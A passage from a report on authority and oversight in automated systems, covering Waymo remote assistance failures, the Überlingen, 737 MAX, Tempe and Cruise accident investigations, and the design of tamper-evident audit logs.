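The staffing figures put only a loose upper limit on how many answers remote agents give per trip. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could give 1.4 million answers a week, or about 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. The true figure could be one answer per trip or one per hundred trips, which would imply very different levels of reliance on remote staff.

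### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation contributed to a power cut across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm the choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

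Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reconstructs the evening of the crisis from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling reporters that it was serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Lurie wrote to Waymo's chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the mayor did not get a clear account of the fleet until 8:24 p.m.

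At a city hearing the following March, officials discussed 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. That is fewer than one for every hundred of the 7,000 successful crossings, though the comparison is rough because people may not have reported every stopped car. Even at a low failure rate, stopped cars can block a fire truck when thousands of crossings take place in one evening. Waymo knows the true number. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the state utilities commission it was a trade secret.

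City staff had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and that one wait lasted 53 minutes. The outage had overloaded both the hotline and the queue of requests from the cars.

Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. This is plausible, since remote staff can handle a check at every dark traffic signal when the fleet is small. CBS News instead reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Both could have happened in different places, but they require different remedies, because more staff would not help a car that has lost its connection.

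In the essay *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a scholar of automated driving law, adds two possible explanations, which he labels as speculation. The cars may have rejected the advice they received, or the software that sorts and assigns requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He also saw robotaxis blocking one another in the pictures, so freeing one car could require moving another first.

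Smith is more critical of what the cars did while they waited. The SAE scale classes a car as level 4 if it can reach a safe state without a person's help. He says level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that instead pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. A car that stops in the middle of a junction to wait for an answer also falls short of what the companies assured Markey, which was that a missing answer does not endanger anyone because the car can stay safe on its own.

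### When every car asks the same question

A company can share a small staff among many cars because the cars normally need help at different times. Suppose each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sent one question every 30 minutes and each answer took 30 seconds. About 100 questions would arrive each minute, and 70 agents could answer 140. If the questions were independent, the number arriving each minute would typically vary by about 10 (the square root of 100) and would exceed 140 in fewer than one of every 10,000 minutes.

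Suppose a power cut affects 600 of the cars. Each reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks the remote staff for help at about one in three. That adds 100 questions a minute, so the queue grows by 60 a minute until enough cars are standing still to slow the arrival of new questions, as in the quarry's dust storm. The planners' estimate may have been accurate for ordinary days, but it fails here because the questions have a single cause and arrive together.

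Growth makes this mistake easier to make. If 20,000 cars sent questions at the same rate, about 667 would arrive each minute, with a standard deviation of about 26. To cover the same four standard deviations, the company would need only about 15 percent spare capacity, compared with 40 percent for the smaller fleet. The larger operation would look more efficient on ordinary days, but a power cut could strand far more cars at once.

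Waymo can transfer work to another centre if one fails, which protects against losing staff but not against a surge in requests for help from its vehicles.

A better response is to make one decision for the whole area. Once a supervisor has confirmed the power cut, the company can instruct every car to treat dark signals as four-way stops, so staff don't have to answer thousands of separate questions. Waymo's update takes a similar approach by giving the cars information about regional outages. But a wrong instruction would affect every car, as with any preset limit. Another option, as in the quarry, is to take vehicles off the road. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more people or move work between centres.

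An update for power cuts may not help when something else affects many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stalled again in San Francisco's holiday traffic. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that later that month a federal lawmaker proposed standards intended to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

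### The school bus in Austin

Unlike the answers in San Francisco, which came too late, the answer in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 arrived in time but was wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Just before 8 a.m. a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody was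 hurt.

The NTSB has not yet given a reason for the agent's mistake. The agent may have misread the image, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly. The two causes Markey's office asks about, lack of a US licence and an outdated picture, seem unlikely. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and a picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown a bus with its lights flashing.

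The senator's office has a better argument when it says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. The car makes the final check, and it can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. When the car asks for help because it lacks information, it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer.

Instead of asking, the car could have stayed put until the bus left. A school bus rarely stops for long, while a mistaken "No" could lead to a child's death. Asking would make sense after a longer wait, in case the bus had broken down or the car had misread a parked one. Waymo could also require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, though two agents looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake.

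#### The recall and the later violations

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because of how its cars behaved around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo traced the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

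The filing does not mention remote staff, and an update to the car's priorities would not prevent an agent's mistake. Violations continued, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the recall. It also reports nine incidents in Atlanta since May 2025.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The number of violations that followed a wrong answer from staff is not public, so outsiders cannot yet divide the blame between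 the software and the staff. The NTSB expected its own inquiry to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, which puts the final report in early 2027.

Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief citing more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin before the district reduced them. Waymo's 23 incidents in about five months would amount to roughly 50 in a school year, or one for every 200 by human drivers. On those figures, Waymo's cars did better only if they accounted for more than one in 200 encounters with stopped school buses. Waymo has said that its cars safely pass through thousands of encounters a week nationwide, but checking the claim requires the number of encounters in Austin for both its cars and human drivers.

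### Growing fleets and missing counts

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio of remote agents to cars, a fleet that size would need about 470 agents on duty at any time, but Waymo expects to need fewer as requests per mile fall. Tesla is growing too. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymo cars on the Texas register on 11 November, although registered cars are not necessarily in service.

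Comparison with Chinese fleets is harder. Waymo told Markey that some Chinese and US companies use remote driving, but Waymo competes with these companies and did not say how often they use it. Even if the Chinese operators published a count of interventions, a minute of remote driving should not be treated as equivalent to a one-word answer to a question.

Crash records are much fuller. Waymo's figures, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. The rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These are the company's own numbers, but they measure the combined performance of cars and remote staff, so they are informative even without a count of requests to the staff. They exclude incidents without a collision, such as blocking a fire truck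 or passing a bus, and cannot be used to measure how much the staff contributed.

The Austin case is one known wrong answer, but the total number of answers is unknown. If agents answered one question for every four trips, Waymo's staff would give 100,000 answers a week. An error rate of 0.2 percent, the figure assumed for the quarry's controllers, would produce 200 wrong answers a week, most of which might go unnoticed. A rate of one in a million would produce one wrong answer every ten weeks. The public record is consistent with either rate.

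It also lacks a baseline for what the cars would have done without an answer. A company could work that out from the kind of case-by-case record that learning to defer requires. Waymo logs every interaction and already measures its agents' correctness, so it could publish an error rate for each type of question without releasing the operating manuals it wants to protect.

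## Accident investigations: who or what had authority

An accident investigation can often show how a particular decision went wrong, which the figures that robotaxi companies publish can't. Investigators can question the people involved and obtain recordings that a company would otherwise keep private. In each of the four cases below, they worked out which person or machine was in control and what information that person or machine had.

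### Überlingen: one crew, two instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft from Bergamo to Brussels were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. They collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders, radar data and radio communications.

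Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. Its computer interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when each will come closest. At that altitude it announces "traffic" when the closest approach is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend.

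If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both pick the same direction at once, the computer in the aircraft with the higher identification code switches to the other direction. The pilots had no equally clear rule for what to do when TCAS and a controller gave them conflicting instructions.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
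|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic" from TCAS | "Traffic" from TCAS |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | Flying level |
| 36 | Begins to descend; "climb" from TCAS | "Descend" from TCAS; the pilot complies about two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | "Increase descent" from TCAS |
| 13 | Descending | Crew reports the TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not notice |
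| 8 | "Increase climb" from TCAS | Descending |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller had told the crew to descend seven seconds before the advisory, and they had already begun to do so.

Each crew obeyed an authority that its own manual supported. The Boeing's operator told pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. The Tupolev's manual described keeping a lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important protection, with TCAS as an additional aid. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but it put the warning in an annex of mainly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgment.

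That freedom was dangerous because TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft. A pilot who ignores an advisory loses its protection, but one who does the opposite also flies towards the altitude to which TCAS has just sent the other aircraft. The software could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only once the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in the new direction. It did not do so here because the two aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in altitude. The designers had restricted reversals because frequent ones would make pilots distrust the system. A later version of the software, 7.1, is better at recognising that one aircraft is not complying and at reversing the instructions.

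The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations on two radio frequencies while also handling a delayed Airbus. His colleague was resting, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen, and he didn't know it. The main telephone system was also off. A controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict alarm 128 seconds before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through. The rules required him to coordinate with Zurich before intervening outside his own area, so he had no authority to act on the alarm, and the controller who had that authority did not know about it.

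BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS advisory. It also blamed the night staffing in Zurich and the contradictory rules about TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller, as the most widely criticised party and reports that the company accepted the criticism.

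Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003, and current guidance from the airline association IATA gives the advisory priority over a conflicting instruction. BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but argued that the pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS can provide. The argument is convincing for this encounter because the aircraft were closing at about 370 metres a second in the dark, and the Tupolev's pilots could not see which advisory TCAS had given the Boeing's crew.

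A ranking also works only if the lower-ranked party knows when the higher-ranked one has given an instruction. Controllers were already supposed to stop instructing an aircraft that was following an advisory, but they depended on the pilots to tell them by radio. The Boeing's crew reported the advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, and simultaneous transmissions made part of the message unintelligible. BFU therefore also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically.

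### How often pilots follow the advisory now

Pilots do not always follow TCAS advisories, even though these take priority over the controller's instructions. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed radar data on 1,176 advisories issued over 12 months in the busiest European airspace. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots were following it correctly in 37.9 percent of cases by the standard measure and 55.0 percent by an alternative one.

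The two measures give different results for a prompt pilot when the aircraft has to change direction. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when TCAS instructs the crew to descend at the same rate. Pilots have 5 seconds to react, and in the next 3 seconds the expected acceleration does little more than stop the climb. A pilot who responds exactly as trained therefore fails the standard measure at 8 seconds. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends that airlines use the alternative measure, which is based on whether the aircraft has reached the speed achievable by then.

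The choice of measure matters most for the error made at Überlingen, flying in the direction opposite to the one TCAS advised. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, pilots did this in 34 percent of cases by the standard measure and 1 percent by the alternative. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the standard measure overcounts these cases. By the alternative, another 31.4 percent of pilots moved in the right direction but too weakly, bringing the total who moved in the right direction to about 86 percent.

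The results were worse for advisories to climb or descend than for advisories to level off. Compliance never exceeded 33 percent by either measure, and even by the alternative measure, pilots did the opposite of what they were told around 5 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, about one in ten pairs of crews receiving such advisories would include at least one crew flying the wrong way. The estimates come from radar, which records altitude imperfectly, and the study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe.

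The priority rule also has no effect when TCAS is off or in a mode that gives no instructions. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, TCAS was not operating on 1,715, and on another 696 it was in a mode that only announces traffic. Together these were about 2 percent of flights.

Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly an advisory correctly, and the aircraft can fly the manoeuvre itself when the autopilot is engaged. This brings airliners closer to the F-16's automatic pull-up. An institution that instead relies on people to obey the machine should measure how often they do, as Michalski and Drozdowski did, because having a written rule is not evidence that people follow it.

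### Boeing 737 MAX: repeated authority from one sensor

Unlike the Tupolev's crew, who had to choose between two instructions, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to counteract software that could move part of the tail by itself. Boeing added this software, called MCAS, because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When that angle became too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

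Boeing originally planned to let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when both an angle-of-attack sensor and a second signal indicated an extreme manoeuvre. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software could act at low speed, where the second signal was not useful. A single angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger MCAS. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released them. MCAS had no limit on total movement, so two activations without a correction could take the stabiliser to or near the end of its travel.

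On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS, and landed safely. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, and 189 people died.

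On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft just after take-off. This crew knew about MCAS and switched off the electric trim. According to AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience*, the aircraft was then going too fast for them to trim it by hand, so they switched the electric trim back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

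The pilots formally had authority over MCAS throughout both flights because they could counter it or switch it off, but to use that authority they had to work out what was happening. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined what Boeing had expected of them. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it, or the other warnings that failure would set off. In the real failures, the control column shook and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions on Boeing 737* (2019) describes alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit". Aerospace America reports the NTSB's finding that crews facing this combination of warnings did not immediately carry out the correct procedure.

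US certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 Boeing simulator test in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the MCAS software and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still relied on the four-second assumption. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first Lion Air crews had to diagnose software they had never heard of.

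When the US aviation regulator, the FAA, cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required three changes to the software's authority.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two sensors; MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after each correction by the pilots | Acts once each time the angle becomes too high |
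| Total effect | No overall limit | Pilots can always counter it by pulling the control column |

The first change improves the input, while the other two limit the damage if the input is still wrong. With only two sensors, the software can't identify which one has failed, so it switches itself off when they disagree. This is acceptable because the aircraft can still fly without MCAS. Switching off would be a poor choice for the only system that keeps a haul truck from hitting people. That system should stop the truck when its sensors disagree.

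The FAA also required simulator training. The NTSB made seven recommendations on certification. KALW (2019) quotes the NTSB's criticism that Boeing had not tested how the combined alerts might affect pilots' choice of procedure. The NTSB said its own work did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the countries in charge of the investigations.

### Tempe: a car that waited for its driver

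Uber, unlike Boeing, restricted what its software could do because it feared false alarms. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel. It hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report describes how the software classified her.

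| Seconds before impact | Classification | The car's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Continues |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Continues |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Continues |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
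| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

The software had detected her in time to stop, but whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and so failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The one-second suppression was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over. After that second, the car would brake up to its permitted limit if that could still prevent a collision. If not, it would only sound an alert and slow gently. If the car had braked at its limit of 7 m/s² as soon as the suppression began, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 20 mph instead of 39 and might not have killed her.

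The driver was supposed to cover this gap. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help even an attentive driver, but such a driver could have seen Herzberg earlier without it.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. One reason was that the brake unit could not rank two braking commands if both systems sent one. Uber avoided this conflict by taking braking authority away from Volvo's system, which would probably have helped. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

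The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their complacency, and it attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. The Volvo test-track experiments suggest that drivers supervising a car that usually drives well will predictably come to trust it, so Uber needed a safeguard that did not depend on one person staying alert.

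After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. It also installed a system that monitored drivers' attention in real time and set up formal safety management. Uber ran the revised software on the recorded data from the crash, and it began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because Uber already knew about this accident, the result indicates that it had fixed that fault but is little evidence about other faults.

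### Cruise: a stop routine for the wrong collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and drove off. The robotaxi had no one on board to take over. It braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

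The most detailed public account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, both hired by Cruise. Exponent concluded that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Cruise's cars were supposed to move out of traffic after a minor side impact, which is sensible when the car can tell that nobody is in danger. Part of the woman's body remained visible to one of the cameras, but the software no longer tracked her as a person. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have checked before driving on.

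No person approved the pull-over. The car made it on its own authority, even though its information was much worse than before the crash. Waiting would have blocked some traffic, while moving could kill someone. The car therefore needed strong evidence that nobody was underneath it, and failing to detect anyone was not enough. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after a similar crash.

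Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. In meetings that day, staff played a video to officials over an unreliable internet connection and did not mention the second movement. Cruise also left it out of a written crash report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the staff had meant the video to show officials what happened and had not intended to deceive them, but it criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

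California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The next month its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise could correct the software fault within weeks, but it never regained the trust it lost by withholding details of the crash.

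### Faults that recur

Most of the faults appear in more than one of the accidents, sometimes in a different form.

| Fault | Überlingen | 737 MAX | Tempe | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two authorities without a ranking | Controller and TCAS | Pilots and MCAS took turns moving the stabiliser | Two braking systems, so Uber disabled one | None |
| Authority out of proportion to the input | None | Too much for one sensor | Too little, given how long the car had tracked an object | Too much after the car lost track of the pedestrian |
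| Human check without time or information | Controller had no visual warning | Crews faced misleading alarms | Alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | No human check |
| Stop routine applied to the wrong situation | None | None | Gentle slowing when only hard braking could help | Pulling over with a person underneath |

A quarry can often resolve conflicting instructions by letting any "stop" prevail. If a controller tells a truck to proceed but the truck's laser scanner detects an object, the truck should stay where it is. This rule would not have helped at Überlingen, where climbing and descending were equally safe provided the other aircraft did the opposite. When machines must coordinate their movements, someone has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority.

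Designers should limit each of the software's actions according to the harm it would do if the input were wrong, rather than reduce the software's authority overall. The 737 MAX on its own might support an overall reduction, but Tempe is a counterexample. Unnecessary hard braking on a nearly empty road at night does little harm, while wrongly pushing an airliner's nose down near the ground can kill everyone on board. After a collision, moving a vehicle even slowly requires better evidence than keeping it still.

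More time alone does not make a human check effective. The Lion Air crew had about 11 minutes, far longer than the Tempe driver had, but their instruments did not show that one sensor was causing all the warnings. An institution that relies on a person to intervene should test that person with everything the real fault would produce, including the alarms.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the institution behind it. She developed the idea partly from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

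The Tempe crash fits the description best. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime, but they later charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she had been watching her phone. But Uber, which faced no criminal penalty, had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, delayed braking by its own system, and put her in the car alone. The NTSB assigned responsibility much more widely than the courts did.

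The other three fit less well. The Zurich controller suffered the worst personal consequences of anyone at Skyguide, since a man whose wife and children had died at Überlingen killed him in 2004. But BFU criticised the management, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing pointed to the crew's actions and to maintenance, but two years after the second crash it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

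In San Francisco the robotaxi had no operator to blame, and the consequences fell on the company and its executives. Blame may shift to remote staff as fleets come to rely on them. When a remote agent gives a wrong answer, as in Austin, the mistake is clearly recorded, but the choice of question, the time pressure and the camera view are much less visible.

Elish's idea is therefore more useful as a warning than as a prediction. An institution can apply it to its own framework by asking whether each person who would be held responsible for an accident could have prevented it with the time, information and controls they were given. Uber's driver could have prevented the collision by watching the road, but she could not have made the automated system brake earlier.

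### Hindsight and missing cases

Four accidents are too few to show how common any of these faults is, and investigators choose cases because something went badly wrong. The Lion Air flight on 28 October, which landed safely, is a rare exception, and it is on record mainly because the next flight crashed. Nobody has counted how often a Cruise car pulled over safely after a minor collision, or how often a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS did no harm. Without such counts, an institution can't tell whether removing a fault would prevent many accidents or only the one that revealed it.

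Knowing the outcome also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. The Zurich controller had worked alone at night many times without trouble. But some warnings were clear beforehand. In January 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. Boeing had its ten-second simulator result six years before the first MAX crash.

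Official reports can also contain mistakes. *Final Report*, a re-analysis of the Überlingen investigation from the University of Glasgow, found minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version of the BFU's report. Investigators have also disagreed about more important matters. Ethiopia's final report attributed the sensor failure on the second MAX to an electrical fault. The NTSB, working from the same flight data, concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor, and complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to what the crew did.

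## Audit trails: records that can show who decided

The BFU could reconstruct the last minute before the Überlingen collision because it had flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings. If a truck passes too close to a survey crew, nobody can collect such data afterward, so the operator has to decide beforehand what to record, how to protect it and who will read it.

### What an entry has to contain

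A useful entry lets someone who was not there answer seven questions.

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| What did the machine sense? | Sensor data, its age, and which sensors were working |
| What was it running? | Software, map and hardware versions; the threshold in force |
| What did it choose? | Task, estimated risk, proposed action, action carried out |
| Did it ask? | Exact question, time sent, deadline |
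| What did the person see and answer? | Screen contents, the person's role and code, answer, time taken |
| Who held control? | Each transfer of authority, its time and grounds, and whether the recipient took over |
| What happened? | Movement, stop or contact, and what anyone later found out |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends most of these fields. It includes the recipient's acceptance because, when control is ambiguous, each party may expect the other to act. The quarry might record one escalated decision as follows.

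| Field | Entry 48,213, truck 17 |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:07.2 on the truck's clock |
| Task and place | Loaded, 30 km/h, haul road 3, heading for the crusher |
| Versions | Perception software 8.4.1; road map 212; threshold table 12 |
| Sensed | Object 0.6 m high, 38 m ahead; images and laser scan stored; all sensors working |
| Risk and threshold | Chance of harm 0.011; truck may act alone below 0.0025 |
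| Proposed action | Drive on at 10 km/h |
| Action | Stopped at 14:03:12.0 and asked "Is the road clear?" |
| Shown to controller | Front camera image, 0.4 seconds old; no laser scan |
| Answer | Controller C4 opened the question at 14:03:30 and answered "No, wait" at 14:03:41 |
| Authority | Truck until 14:03:12; controller C4 accepted control of the release at 14:03:30 |
| Outcome | Crew removed a rock; C4 released the truck at 14:22:10 |

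If C4 had wrongly answered "Yes", the screen field would show that the controller never saw the truck's laser scan. An investigator could then question the design of the screen as well as the controller's judgment. The threshold needs a separate record of each change and who approved it, because an increase last month can explain why a truck did not send a question.

The release field should identify the event that set the truck moving, even if no controller intended the truck to move. In the 2019 incident in Western Australia, two trucks resumed moving because someone deactivated a different vehicle. A log that recorded only direct commands would not have shown why they started.

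### Clocks, storage and retention

If the control room's clock runs two seconds ahead of the truck's, and the truck moves half a second after a controller releases it, the two logs will seem to show it moving 1.5 seconds before the release. Synchronising both clocks to a common source prevents most such errors. The truck can also store the number of the release command it acted on, which establishes the order without any clock.

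UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows a timestamp to be wrong by up to a second but requires the recorder to preserve the order of entries with the same timestamp. Timestamps this precise can show who was driving a minute before a crash, but they would not be enough to compare two devices' records of the Tempe crash, where the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The record also has to survive the accident. Regulation 157 requires data to remain retrievable after a serious impact and without the vehicle's main power. But UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), notes from a working group under the UN body for vehicle rules, lists fire-resistant storage as unresolved. A truck can send a copy to the control room, but the accident may involve a lost connection, so the truck also needs onboard storage.

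The regulation also, in effect, makes a working recorder part of the operating envelope, and mines could adopt the same rule. A driver can't switch on automated lane keeping unless the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during a trip, the car must prompt the driver to take over.

Recorders with limited memory overwrite their oldest data. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the event. A truck's recorder should therefore lock the relevant data automatically after a collision. The operator should keep other entries long enough to discover faults that emerge slowly, such as a bad software release that causes only a few odd incidents a month.

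### Detecting an altered entry

*Hash chaining* makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the recorder calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint.

The table uses a toy function that a reader can check by hand. The recorder starts with a fingerprint of 5. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's code, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. Someone later changes the controller's answer from "wait" (code 20) to "proceed" (code 21).

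| Entry | Original code | Original fingerprint | Altered code | Correct fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Truck asks | 12 | 47 | 12 | 47 |
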